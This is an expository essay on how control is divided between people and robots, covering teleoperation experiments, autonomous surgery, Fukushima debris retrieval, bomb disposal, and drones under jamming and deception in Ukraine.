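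Brooks and Sheridan also compared the times as ratios, first dividing the time in each manual mode by the time with force feedback. For a given task, these ratios rose with the complexity of the mode and were roughly the same for beginners and trained operators. They differed between tasks, broadly in line with how many independent movements the main part of the task required: one for turning a valve, two for removing a nut, three for sampling, and six (three directions and three rotations) for fetching or returning a tool. Under rate control, sampling was relatively harder than removing a nut. The exception to the pattern came with a replica arm that lacked force feedback, where sampling was relatively easier because only the nut required the operator to judge force.

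The second set divides manual time by supervisory time, so a ratio above 1 means delegation saved time. Fetching and returning tools gained the most. The rack's position was known, so the operator didn't have to locate it, and the program could detect a small shift in the rack and store the new position for next time. Untrained people gained more than trained ones, as expected, since the computer's part takes the same time for any operator.

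Supervisory control usually led to fewer errors than master–slave control too, although the difference was sometimes negligible. Most errors were collisions. Supervisory control also introduced a new error, because people sorting blocks quickly sometimes pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket. Switches were slower than the joystick but often caused fewer collisions. Operators took more care with them, and when they turned the valve, the switches locked every other movement.

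These comparisons rest on very few people. The main figures come from two trained operators for the tool and nut tasks and from three people for sampling. Only one person did the valve and digging tasks. That must have been Brooks, since he did all six tasks. He had designed the system and had over 200 hours of practice with manipulators. Each condition usually had five runs, and the report gives no significance tests for its main comparisons.

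Brooks and Sheridan calculated, rather than measured, the supervisory control times for the nut and the valve, adding the computer's constant working time to the time people had taken to locate the target by hand. The totals therefore leave out any hesitation in handing over control. They also leave out the time needed to write the programs, which matters little for nuts removed every day but a great deal for a single leaking valve. On the other hand, each task was treated separately. Brooks and Sheridan expected that an operator who did several in a row would have to locate the first target only once, and that supervisory control might then outperform even master–slave control with force feedback.

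They had also expected manual control to work better on simple tasks and supervisory control to work better as tasks became more complex. The results neither confirmed nor refuted this. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Starr, 1981) reports a preliminary evaluation in which people finished tasks faster when they traded control with a computer, and preferred this to manual control.

### Which movements need help

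More recent experiments explain part of the MIT pattern. In *Formalized Task Characterization for Human-Robot Autonomy Allocation*, Young, Miller and colleagues asked 20 people to move a block with a robot arm and a joystick. The joystick controlled three movements at a time, and a button switched between shifting the block and rotating it. Each person did 13 tasks, once alone and once with shared control, which averaged the person's command with one from software given the block's destination.

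| Movement required | Average time alone | Average time with shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Two shifts, no rotation | 17.6 s | 17.5 s |
| One shift, one rotation | 49.8 s | 43.4 s |
| One shift, two rotations | 60.3 s | 18.1 s |
| Three shifts, three rotations | 77.6 s | 31.1 s |

The rows show four of the 13 tasks. Across all 13, shared control cut the average time from 57.7 to 26.0 seconds and the average score on a workload questionnaire from 73.9 to 40.0. In a statistical model of the unassisted times, each rotation added 16 to 19 seconds and each shift added 3 to 8. Assistance did not help with the task that had no rotations, so a designer could leave movement without rotation to the person and use the software only for turning and aligning.

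*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) compared ways of dividing grasping and placement between a person and a robot. Thirteen people used a hand-held controller to sort three objects into coloured boxes. In shared control, the person brought the gripper close and pressed a button, and the robot made the final grasp or placement. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole movement and the person approved or corrected it. When the software made no errors, supervisory control gave the best performance and the lowest workload, and people liked it most, although they were least engaged.

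The same people then worked with software that made one to three errors in every six actions. Some errors were wrong choices, such as picking up the wrong object, while others were physical, such as missing the grasp. More frequent errors worsened performance and increased workload in both modes, but did not reliably make people switch to a lower level of automation. People remained willing to use the automation if its errors took little effort to correct.

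This is useful evidence about supervision but weaker evidence about touch, because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of the objects and boxes and restricted the gripper's rotation. This removed much of what made the tasks at MIT and in Young's experiment difficult.

Correcting a bad grasp also depends on noticing it. In Valiton, Baez and colleagues' *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, 14 people watched a nursing robot sort five cups while they answered arithmetic questions aloud. The robot paused for their approval before each action, and the researchers planted 11 to 15 errors in each trial. People preferred a camera on the robot's free hand for spotting a misaligned gripper. Software that moved this camera automatically helped them decide faster, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. When the software also chose which camera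 to show, they became less confident.

The pause helps with errors that are visible before contact, such as a gripper too far to one side of a cup. If the cup starts to slip after the fingers close, the pause can't help, and a force or touch sensor on the robot has to detect the slip.

### Dividing up surgical work

Surgery requires fine alignment on soft tissue that stretches and tears. *Haptics and Supervisory Control in Telesurgery* reviews early experiments on which tasks a surgeon should do directly, with force feedback, and which should be left to a computer beside the patient.

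Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017), in *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, matched the degree of supervision to the way people gave commands. Participants moved the robot in small steps with a keyboard, guided it along a path with one of three motion-sensing devices, or ordered whole actions by speech. In the last mode, the robot did the task alone. Ten engineering students each used two of the five interfaces, five times each. The harder of the two tasks was to move three rings between pegs, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons.

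| Method | Average time | Rings dropped per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Leap Motion (hand tracking) | 360 s | 1.30 |
| Keyboard | 272 s | 0.15 |
| Omega (motion controller) | 121 s | 0.20 |
| Hydra (motion controller) | 108 s | 0.20 |
| Spoken commands | 77 s | 0.20 |
| Robot alone | 61 s | 0.70 |

The robot was fastest alone but dropped almost a quarter of the rings. When a person ordered each action, trials took 16.5 seconds longer, but the robot dropped one fewer ring every two trials on average. Human involvement was less useful for a simple straight incision, where computer control was the most accurate option.

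Zhou and colleagues conclude that engaging the user more improves accuracy on complex tasks but takes more time. Their figures support this for the change from full automation to spoken commands. Closer control than that took longer without clearly reducing drops, and hand tracking was the slowest method and had the most drops. The interface changed along with the degree of supervision, so the experiment cannot show whether poor results came from the way of supervising or from an awkward device.

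### A robot that clips and cuts

By 2025, robots could do much longer pieces of surgery alone. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University and tested on gallbladders taken from dead pigs. The robot did one phase of gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon closes off and cuts the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body. It had to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on each vessel and cut each one between clips. The researchers divided this into 17 steps.

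The system uses two neural networks. The first uses camera images to choose the next instruction in plain language, and the second turns that instruction into movements. If the gripper misses, the first network can issue a correction, such as to move an arm slightly to the left, and a person can give the same kind of correction in words. Both networks learned from about 17 hours of human demonstrations.

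In the final test, the robot completed all 17 steps without human intervention on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before. It took a little over five minutes per gallbladder, which was slower than a surgeon, and corrected itself about six times on each. Without those corrections, many of the runs would probably have failed, so recovering from errors mattered as much as precision.

The result complicates the case for force sensing, because SRT-H used images from the endoscope and small cameras near the instruments and did not measure the force on the tissue. This is more feasible than it would be with a steel valve, because a position error of a millimetre produces little force on soft tissue, and the tissue visibly deforms when an instrument pulls on it. A camera close to the instruments can therefore show some of what a surgeon would feel, but not, for example, how firmly a clip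 grips the vessel inside it.

Eight successes are also a small sample, which rules out only failure rates above about 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. SRT-H had not operated on a living animal or person when Kim and colleagues published their results.

*Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), that sewed together the cut ends of intestines in living pigs. The software proposed plans for the stitches, an operator chose one, and the robot carried it out while tracking the tissue. This was supervisory control, because a person made the choice that the later system made by itself. The researchers followed the pigs for a week, and report that the robot's stitching was more consistent than that of expert surgeons working by hand or by teleoperation.

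In human patients, most surgical robots still leave the movements to the surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US regulator had cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86 percent at the lowest of five levels, where the robot only assists, and 6 percent at the third, called conditional autonomy. None was at the top two levels.

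Some machines do remove tissue from living patients by themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan. Certain orthopaedic robots mill bone to fit an implant, and a system for treating enlarged prostates cuts tissue with a water jet. Both tasks avoid much of the difficulty in the gallbladder trials. Bone keeps its shape, so a scan made beforehand remains accurate if the robot tracks or clamps the leg. The water jet removes tissue without having to grip it.

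In a living patient, the gallbladder moves with each breath, and bleeding can hide the duct from the camera. The eight gallbladders on the bench neither moved with breathing nor bled, so the trials did not show how SRT-H would respond when the camera image it depends on gets worse.

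## Hazard, and whether mistakes can be undone

A misplaced cut on one of those eight gallbladders would have harmed nobody. In a living patient, the same mistake could open the bile duct, though the surgeon beside the operating table would be safe. By contrast, radiation harms a worker who enters the contaminated valve room even if she turns the wheel correctly.

A task can be hazardous in two ways. Site hazard is the danger that a workplace poses to anyone in it, and it is a reason to send a robot instead of a person. Error hazard is the harm that the robot could do by making a mistake, which is a reason to keep relying on a person's judgement.

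### Site hazard and error hazard

A job can involve either hazard without the other.

| | A mistake does little lasting harm | A mistake does serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Site safe for people** | Moving boxes in a warehouse | Removing a gallbladder |
| **Site dangerous for people** | Photographing an empty, contaminated corridor with a spare robot | Retrieving melted nuclear fuel, disarming a bomb |

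Distance or a thick wall protects operators from hazards at the site, whether a person or the robot itself controls the movements. Goertz's manipulators protected operators who still made every movement themselves. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, workers there used robots that had some autonomous abilities but controlled them entirely by hand. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, attribute this to a lack of trust in autonomous systems. Letting the robots steer themselves would have made the operators safer only if it had allowed them to finish sooner or stand further away.

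A site's hazard can strengthen the case for autonomy indirectly, when whatever makes the site dangerous also comes with a poor communication link. Thick concrete weakens radio signals, and signals take minutes to reach a planet where nobody can survive. An equally deadly room with a good cable connection doesn't provide this reason to delegate.

If a robot breaks down, someone may have to fetch it and face the site hazard that the robot was there to remove. When two driverless trucks lost their connection at a mine in Western Australia, the operators who went to recover them were in danger.

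### What makes an error hazardous

Error hazard depends partly on how much harm a mistake does (severity) and on how much of that harm later work can repair, and how quickly (reversibility). Picking up a dropped box takes a few seconds, but if a hand-wheel shears off, part of the plant may have to stay shut until someone replaces the valve. Reversibility can also change abruptly within a task. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut the gallbladders, could release a bad grip and try again, but it could not undo a cut.

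The hazard also depends on who is exposed. An arm that swings too wide may dent a crate if it works behind a fence, but in a kitchen it could break a child's wrist. Trained staff can accept the risk and step back, but passers-by who don't know the robot is there can do neither. Fencing off or evacuating an area therefore makes errors less hazardous, even if the robot itself doesn't improve.

The remaining factor is whether the robot has a safe state in which to wait for help. Without one, even a robot that correctly detects a problem may have no harmless way to respond.

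These factors determine how reliable the robot must be compared with a person. Let L be the loss from a serious mistake, G the gain from delegating the task once, and p(robot) and p(person) the chances of such a mistake when each is in control. Delegation is worthwhile if

G > (p(robot) − p(person)) × L

Suppose delegating a task saves one hour. If a mistake takes 10 hours to repair, the robot can make at most one more mistake than a person in every 10 tasks before delegation loses time overall. If the repair takes 1,000 hours, the limit is one more mistake in every 1,000 tasks. If a mistake closes a building for 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the limit is one more in every 100,000. If the person never made a mistake, showing that a robot met this last limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

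Deaths and injuries don't convert into hours of repair, but they can be compared in the same way. A larger L strengthens the case for whichever makes fewer serious mistakes, the robot or the person, so high stakes can favour delegation. For rare or one-off tasks, though, people seldom know either error rate well.

### When stopping is safe

| Machine | If it stops where it is | Where it can wait for help |
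|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm | Usually harmless, as long as the gripper keeps hold of the box | Where it is |
| Car in a traffic lane | Harmless in a queue, dangerous just beyond a blind bend | A parking space or hard shoulder |
| Aircraft with fixed wings | It falls | On the ground |
| Surgical tool holding tissue under tension | The tissue may tear as the patient breathes | Nowhere, until someone relieves the tension |

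The warehouse arm is the easiest of these to delegate work to, because stopping it in an emergency requires no understanding of the situation. A simple switch can cut the power, and brakes can hold the joints in place.

A driverless car's software has to select a safe state, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over, using the same perception that may have just failed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the crash for Cruise, reported in 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane.

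A fixed-wing aircraft needs speed to stay up, so its nearest safe state may be a runway an hour away. Engineers can program it to circle or fly home if it loses its link to the operator, but it must then be able to do so without help. A small drone with rotors can hover while it waits, but only until its battery runs down. Remote assistance is therefore suitable only if help can arrive before the safe state ends.

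A surgical instrument holding tissue under tension may have no harmless automatic response. If it freezes, the tissue moves against a rigid tool. If it lets go, the tissue springs back and may pull a half-closed clip off an artery. Someone at the table has to take over holding the tissue, so a surgeon needs to stay within reach even if the robot does the cutting.

### Retrieving melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi

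In three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors, the fuel and its metal cladding melted and then hardened into an estimated 880 tonnes of debris, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor*. The debris is being removed remotely because of radiation. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reported readings of up to about 15 to 70 grays per hour along a probe's route into the Unit 2 reactor in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026). These were the first measurements inside a melted-down reactor at the plant, according to China Daily's *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor* (2026). A whole-body dose of 4 to 5 grays kills about half of people who get no treatment, and at 70 grays per hour a person would receive that dose in about four minutes.

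TEPCO took its first samples from Unit 2 with a telescopic device that worked like a fishing rod with a gripper. TEPCO had planned to do this in 2021, but the work slipped by about three years, partly because of delays in developing the equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 22 August 2024, workers halted the operation because five 1.5-metre pipes for pushing the device into the reactor were in the wrong order. Newsday reports that this took nearly three weeks to fix. Cameras on the device then failed in September.

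The gripper finally picked up a piece of debris on 30 October. TEPCO would proceed only if the radiation 20 centimetres from the sample was below 24 millisieverts per hour. The reading was below that limit, and the company completed the retrieval on 7 November. The sample weighed 0.693 grams, and a second, retrieved in April 2025, weighed 0.187 grams, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry (METI). Together they make up about one-billionth of the debris.

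None of these delays came from a bad decision by a robot. People were also still exposed to some of the hazard. Workers had to adjust the device's position by hand on site, and Newsday describes people in full protective gear slowly pulling it out.

Its successor is a robot arm that is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement. IRID (2026), a Japanese research institute for nuclear decommissioning, developed it in a project that began in 2017. The arm has to enter the containment vessel, the structure around the reactor, through an opening that leaves a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres. If a straight 22-metre arm pivots at one end by a twentieth of a degree, the other end moves 19 millimetres.

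TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) explains that engineers programmed the arm's movements after repeated tests on full-size copies of the opening and pipes. In a remote operations room, an operator uses a mouse to move the arm through these programs while watching its speed, its joint angles, the camera images and a virtual model of the surroundings. The sealed metal box that houses the long arm also holds a two-armed robot, which people control directly to change the long arm's tools and cameras and to pack the samples.

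The long arm therefore makes complicated movements automatically but decides very little, because people specified and tested its route in advance. They could do this because the opening stays in the same place. The two-armed robot probably remains under manual control because it handles many different objects at close quarters.

TEPCO has also planned for breakdowns. Some of its responses would cost only time, while others would end the investigation or sacrifice the arm.

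| Failure | TEPCO's planned response | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures too poor for precise work | Withdraw the arm into its box and replace the cameras | Time |
| Arm joint | Withdraw the arm and test it | Time |
| Tip of the arm | Cut the tip away and recover the rest | The rest of the investigation |
| Arm stuck, or two-armed robot beyond remote control | Consider cutting the arm away and recovering the rest of the system | The arm and a lot of time |

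TEPCO's February 2026 edition of the same report describes rehearsals for some of these failures. Such preparations make more failures reversible, though not rarer. In one rehearsal, the two-armed robot used a power tool to turn a motor that was assumed to have failed and drive the arm back into the box. In another, operators released the clutch on a joint and the robot folded the arm by pulling on it. TEPCO also confirmed that operators could withdraw the arm using the program and the virtual model if every camera failed.

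Stopping the arm inside the vessel is safe only temporarily, because radiation continues to damage the equipment. TEPCO could not confirm that the original cameras tolerated as much radiation as their manufacturer had specified. It replaced the most exposed ones with another type, but these cannot survive the planned dose either, so operators will have to change them during the work. TEPCO also plans longer working days to reduce the total time the arm spends inside. Operators monitor the arm's motor current so that they can withdraw the arm before a fault develops.

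Some faults appeared before the arm entered the vessel. TEPCO (2026) traced a communications error to water inside a connector. In July 2026, engineers could not release a brake on one of the arm's joints. The brake clamps when the power is off so that the joint holds its position, which makes a power cut less dangerous but can also leave the arm stuck. Vibration did not free the brake, and TEPCO concluded that the motor needed replacing. The fault would have been much harder to fix deep inside the vessel, but the arm was still in its box, with the valve to the vessel closed.

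Operators first inserted the robot arm at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 2 on 2 October 2026, after four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). That day they extended it about 1.2 metres, washed away deposits with high-pressure water and closed the valve about three hours later (*福島第１原発２号機を調査*). They still have to cut away rails and cables and map the interior. *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports that the whole job is expected to take about half a year and that retrieval of several grams of debris is planned for 2027. Full-scale removal will not begin until 2037 at the earliest, according to Japan Today's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026).

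Remote work on intact fuel in the same building has gone much faster. In June 2026, workers began using remotely operated cranes to remove fuel assemblies from Unit 2's storage pool, where radiation is also high. They had practised on dummies of almost the same shape and weight, according to *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026). The Japanese version, *２号機燃料取り出し「順調」*, adds that they had moved 126 of 615 assemblies, each in less than an hour, before a planned pause on 19 October. People operate the machines remotely in both jobs. The main difference is that a fuel assembly has a known shape and position, so operators could rehearse most of the work.

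김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, cites a Nikkei report that the Japanese government and TEPCO planned to set up a consortium in 2026 on autonomous AI-controlled robots for the Fukushima clean-up. These could include drones to survey buildings and arms to cut and remove pipes. Surveying is easier to delegate than cutting, because a lost drone can usually be replaced, whereas cutting the wrong pipe could release contamination.

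### Bomb disposal

The British Army began using Wheelbarrow, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, in Northern Ireland in 1972, and police and armed forces around the world now use similar machines. The team first clears the area. An operator then drives the robot to the device, examines it with cameras or X-rays, and may fire a disruptor, which typically uses a jet of water to tear the bomb's circuit apart before it can detonate the explosive.

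The team uses a robot because the site is dangerous, but the operator keeps direct control of it because a mistake can still put people at risk. If everyone has left the area, a mistake may destroy only the robot and some property. But a badly aimed shot can also leave a damaged bomb in an unknown condition, and if the robot cannot finish the job, someone may have to approach the bomb in a protective suit. The evacuation may also be incomplete, for instance if some patients cannot leave a hospital.

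Bombs also differ, so the operator has to work out how each one functions, and a robot's success with others may be weak evidence that it will succeed with this one. The operator often has enough time to control the robot directly, because they can stop the arm and think. If the bomb has a timer, stopping is no longer safe.

Other parts of the job are easier to delegate. If a robot takes a wrong turn while driving across an empty car park, it can usually come back. Some versions of the American PackBot could move their arm to stored positions, turn themselves upright after a fall and retrace their path if they lost the radio link.

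If a bomb-disposal robot loses its link to the operator while driving, it makes sense for it to retrace its path. If its gripper is holding a wire, it should normally stay still, because driving away would pull on the wire. The automatic response to a lost link therefore has to change once the robot touches the bomb. The decision to fire the disruptor is the strongest candidate for direct human control, because firing cannot be undone.

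### What nuclear regulators have said

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024 (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The principles cover AI in general and are neither requirements nor official guidance. Any later rules would have to go through each agency's usual process.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the paper discusses how to manage an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy. These roughly correspond to the hazard of an error and the degree of delegation. It makes sense to consider them together, because a program that sorts inspection photographs on its own could do less harm than one that moves a fuel assembly a few centimetres under supervision.

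The regulators favour using AI but have stated their conditions only broadly. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes the paper as a step towards letting operators use AI "where it is safe and secure to do so". According to NucNet, the regulators also want "the right balance of trust" between people and AI. Neither phrase specifies how reliable a robot must be before it may handle fuel without direct control. The NRC says its work with other countries supports "harmonization of regulatory thinking", which still falls short of a common standard.

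World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as saying that a possible benefit of AI is work in hazardous areas, where it could reduce the risk to workers and potentially reduce error. Fewer errors would come from the AI itself, but the lower risk to workers comes mainly from keeping them away from the hazard. AI therefore reduces that risk further only if it replaces work that people would otherwise have to do on site.

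### Tired operators also make mistakes

Direct control preserves a person's judgement only if the person is in a condition to use it. Chiou and colleagues describe how operators made mistakes while using robots to search the rubble of the World Trade Center after the September 2001 attacks. The operators were short of sleep, and dust and poor lighting limited what the robots' sensors could show them. At Fukushima in 2011, plant workers with brief training controlled robots for many hours in protective suits, sometimes while their radiation alarms were going off.

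These cases show that teleoperation can go wrong, but not that the autonomous systems of the time would have done better. Chiou and colleagues point out that disaster sites are highly unstructured and that the work often requires critical decisions based on incomplete information. The evidence for delegating driving is stronger. In their navigation trials, people did better when they could switch between manual and autonomous driving than with either mode alone.

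Fatigue raises p(person) in the inequality, so it can change who should be in control. Suppose an operator makes a serious mistake in one task out of 200 when rested and one out of 50 when tired, and the robot makes one in every 100 tasks. The operator is safer at the start of the shift, but the robot is safer by the end, when the operator is tired.

Better working conditions for operators can be an alternative to more autonomy for the robot. The Fukushima operators of 2011 were under strain partly because, even with robots, they had to work too close to the radiation. TEPCO's operators now work from a remote operations centre and can rehearse on full-size models. If the robot has a safe state, they can also stop when they are tired or the picture is poor.

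Delegating the reversible parts of a task also leaves the operator with more attention for the irreversible parts. An operator who has steered a robot around rubble for six hours is poorly prepared to decide whether to fire a disruptor at a bomb. She can be more alert for that decision if the robot can drive itself to the bomb.

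## Tasks in which someone is trying to make the robot fail

A bomb-disposal operator faces a device that someone built to do harm, possibly with her robot in mind. Unlike rubble or radiation, a bomb-maker who has seen the robot at work can change the next device in response.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a delivery robot completes 99 percent of its trips in normal conditions, but only 20 percent when something covers its main camera. If mud covers the camera on one trip in 100, the robot still completes about 98 percent of all trips. But if a gang learns to cover the camera, the same robot will complete only 20 percent of the trips the gang targets.

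If condition i occurs with probability pᵢ and the robot succeeds in it with probability sᵢ, the robot's average success rate is Σ pᵢsᵢ. An opponent who can bring about any of the conditions will pick the one with the lowest sᵢ. A weakness that barely affects the average because it is rare can then determine whether the robot succeeds.

An opponent who finds a flaw that chance would expose only once in 1,000 trips can exploit it on every trip, against every robot with the same software. They can also wait for the worst moment, such as when a gripper is holding a wire.

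Paul Scharre recounts an informal test of this kind in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot's software to detect US Marines as they walked around. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote, not a published experiment, but six days of data on people walking clearly did little to prepare the software for people trying to evade it.

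Success rates can also fall over time. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays figures that the Ukrainian armed forces gave to researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute. Nearly 70 percent of Ukraine's GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023–2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025, as Russian defences adapted. These figures come from one side in the war, and they concern rockets, which no pilot steers. Still, a reliability estimate from 2022 would have been badly wrong by 2025, even if the rockets themselves had worked as well as before.

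### Attacks on the link

An opponent can attack the link between person and robot in several ways. Jamming blocks the signal with radio noise. Spoofing sends false positioning signals that make the robot's satellite receiver calculate the wrong position. Hijacking sends commands that the robot accepts as its operator's.

Jamming disrupts teleoperation most, because nobody is steering once the video or the commands stop. Under supervisory control, the robot can continue towards its last goal. Engineers therefore tend to respond by moving functions from the person to the robot. They usually start with keeping the robot steady and navigating, but if the jamming is worst near the target, the robot also has to do the final and most consequential part of the task alone.

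Spoofing can be worse for a robot that nobody is watching. A pilot may notice that the river in the camera image is not where the map puts it, whereas a robot that relies on its receiver will continue in the wrong direction. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate by landmarks. This avoids the false signals but makes the drone depend more on its cameras, which an opponent can also deceive.

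Someone who hijacks a robot's communication link can send only the commands the robot accepts over it. Aurora's design rules out remote driving, so a hijacker could not steer the vehicle. A robot that accepts only goals could still be given a harmful one, and would carry it out competently. Encrypting the link and checking who sent each command protects both robots that can be steered remotely and those that accept only goals.

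Designers also have to reconsider what the robot does when it loses contact, since they usually choose this response with accidents in mind. Anyone with a jammer can send the robot home if it is programmed to return when it loses contact, or choose where it stops if it is programmed to stop and wait.

### Deceiving the robot's perception

Decoys and camouflage are meant to make a robot misidentify what it sees. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The image-recognition program they targeted misread the sign as they intended in 84.8 percent of frames captured from a moving car. They had designed the stickers for that program, and a complete driverless car also has maps and other sensors to fall back on. Still, a human driver would have recognized the stop sign despite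 the stickers.

People are less reliable when the deception is meant for them. A pilot looking at an inflatable tank through a drone's camera may do no better than a computer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) goes further and states that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in the software. It also says the software needs a continuous supply of new battlefield data as the enemy's tricks change. A program may well pick out a vehicle under a net that a tired soldier would miss, but distinguishing a tank from a copy built to have the same features is a different skill.

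People's main advantage over robots in spotting decoys is that they can use information from outside the image. An analyst can ask why a tank is in an open field with no tracks leading to it, whether it has moved recently, and what intercepted messages suggest. This takes time and other sources of information, and a pilot in the last seconds of an attack has little of either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position. Human judgement is therefore most useful against deception before the robot sets off.

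### When the opponent can choose between them

Jamming is a reason to give the robot more to do, and deception is a reason to keep a person involved. Suppose a robot has these chances of completing its mission:

| | Opponent jams the link | Opponent uses decoys |
|---|---|---|
| **A person steers to the end** | 5% | 50% |
| **Software takes over near the target** | 60% | 25% |

If a person always steers, the opponent will learn to jam, and the robot will succeed 5 percent of the time. If the software always takes over, the opponent will use decoys, and the robot will succeed 25 percent of the time. If the team instead lets a person steer on 44 percent of missions, chosen at random, the robot succeeds about 36 percent of the time whichever attack the opponent prepares. This is the highest success rate the team can guarantee with these two methods.

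The numbers are invented, but they show why it can be worth keeping a method that is worse on average, because the opponent then has to prepare for both methods. An opponent who can jam and use decoys at the same time removes that benefit. The jamming can also cut off the person who might have recognised the decoy.

### Drones in Ukraine

The largest test of these ideas is the war in Ukraine. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Most of those used for attacks carry an explosive and fly into the target. Basic FPV drones are purely teleoperated. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that includes 38 interviews, estimates that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

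Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas and kept his own statistics. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About 3 percent failed because the team had no warning of jamming by its own side, and at least another 3 percent failed because of interference from other drones. If the sorties lost to enemy jamming had hit their targets as often as the rest, about 62 percent of all sorties would have hit.

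The 43 percent success rate excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. With those included, the rate was between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined between 30 and 53 percent of requests. Even the lower rate overstates the drones' contribution, because most sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Jajcay estimates that fewer than 10 percent of sorties achieved a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

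His average also combines periods when enemy jammers made flying effectively impossible with periods when the jammers were off and the drones had only their ordinary problems. A commander planning an attack would need to know which to expect, and that depended largely on the enemy.

These figures come from one team in one sector. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* argues that Russian jamming of the control link has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone force, because operators have found ways around it. It identifies the video link as the persistent weakness. This makes sense for teleoperation, since a pilot who cannot see can do little with a drone, even if it still receives every command.

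### Keeping the pilot with a cable

Some drones avoid jamming by using an optical fibre that unwinds behind them instead of a radio. The pilot keeps control all the way to the target, and the drone sends out no radio signal for the enemy to detect. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Ukraine experimented with these drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, while Russia increased production from November 2024. Russian versions typically fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports give ranges of 50 or even 65.

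The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Jajcay did not fly these drones, but says they cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable, and that several pilots he spoke to resisted using them. Cost also limits their use. In 2026, the Kyiv Independent reported that a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China, though Ukraine relies on it much less than Russia does.

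Kostiuk and colleagues claim in their summary that fibre-optic drones made electronic warfare obsolete. Their later statement that the cable has "partially neutralized" it is more accurate, because many drones still use radio. Defenders have to stop fibre-optic drones physically, with nets, guns or other drones.

The defender can also attack the pilot. Ukrainian military sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in early 2026 that Russian forces were hunting drone operators as well as attacking supply routes. A pilot who controls a drone through a cable has to be within the cable's length of the target, so keeping a person in control this way puts that person in some danger. The same sources described fibre-optic drones that lie beside a road until a vehicle approaches, which is possible partly because a drone without a radio transmitter uses less power.

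### Finishing without the pilot

The other answer is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot flies towards the target, selects it in the picture and hands over control for the last few hundred metres. A small computer then tracks the target and steers the drone, even if the link fails. This is traded control, although the pilot may never get control back. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that simpler systems follow a patch of contrast in the image, while more advanced ones are trained to distinguish types of object.

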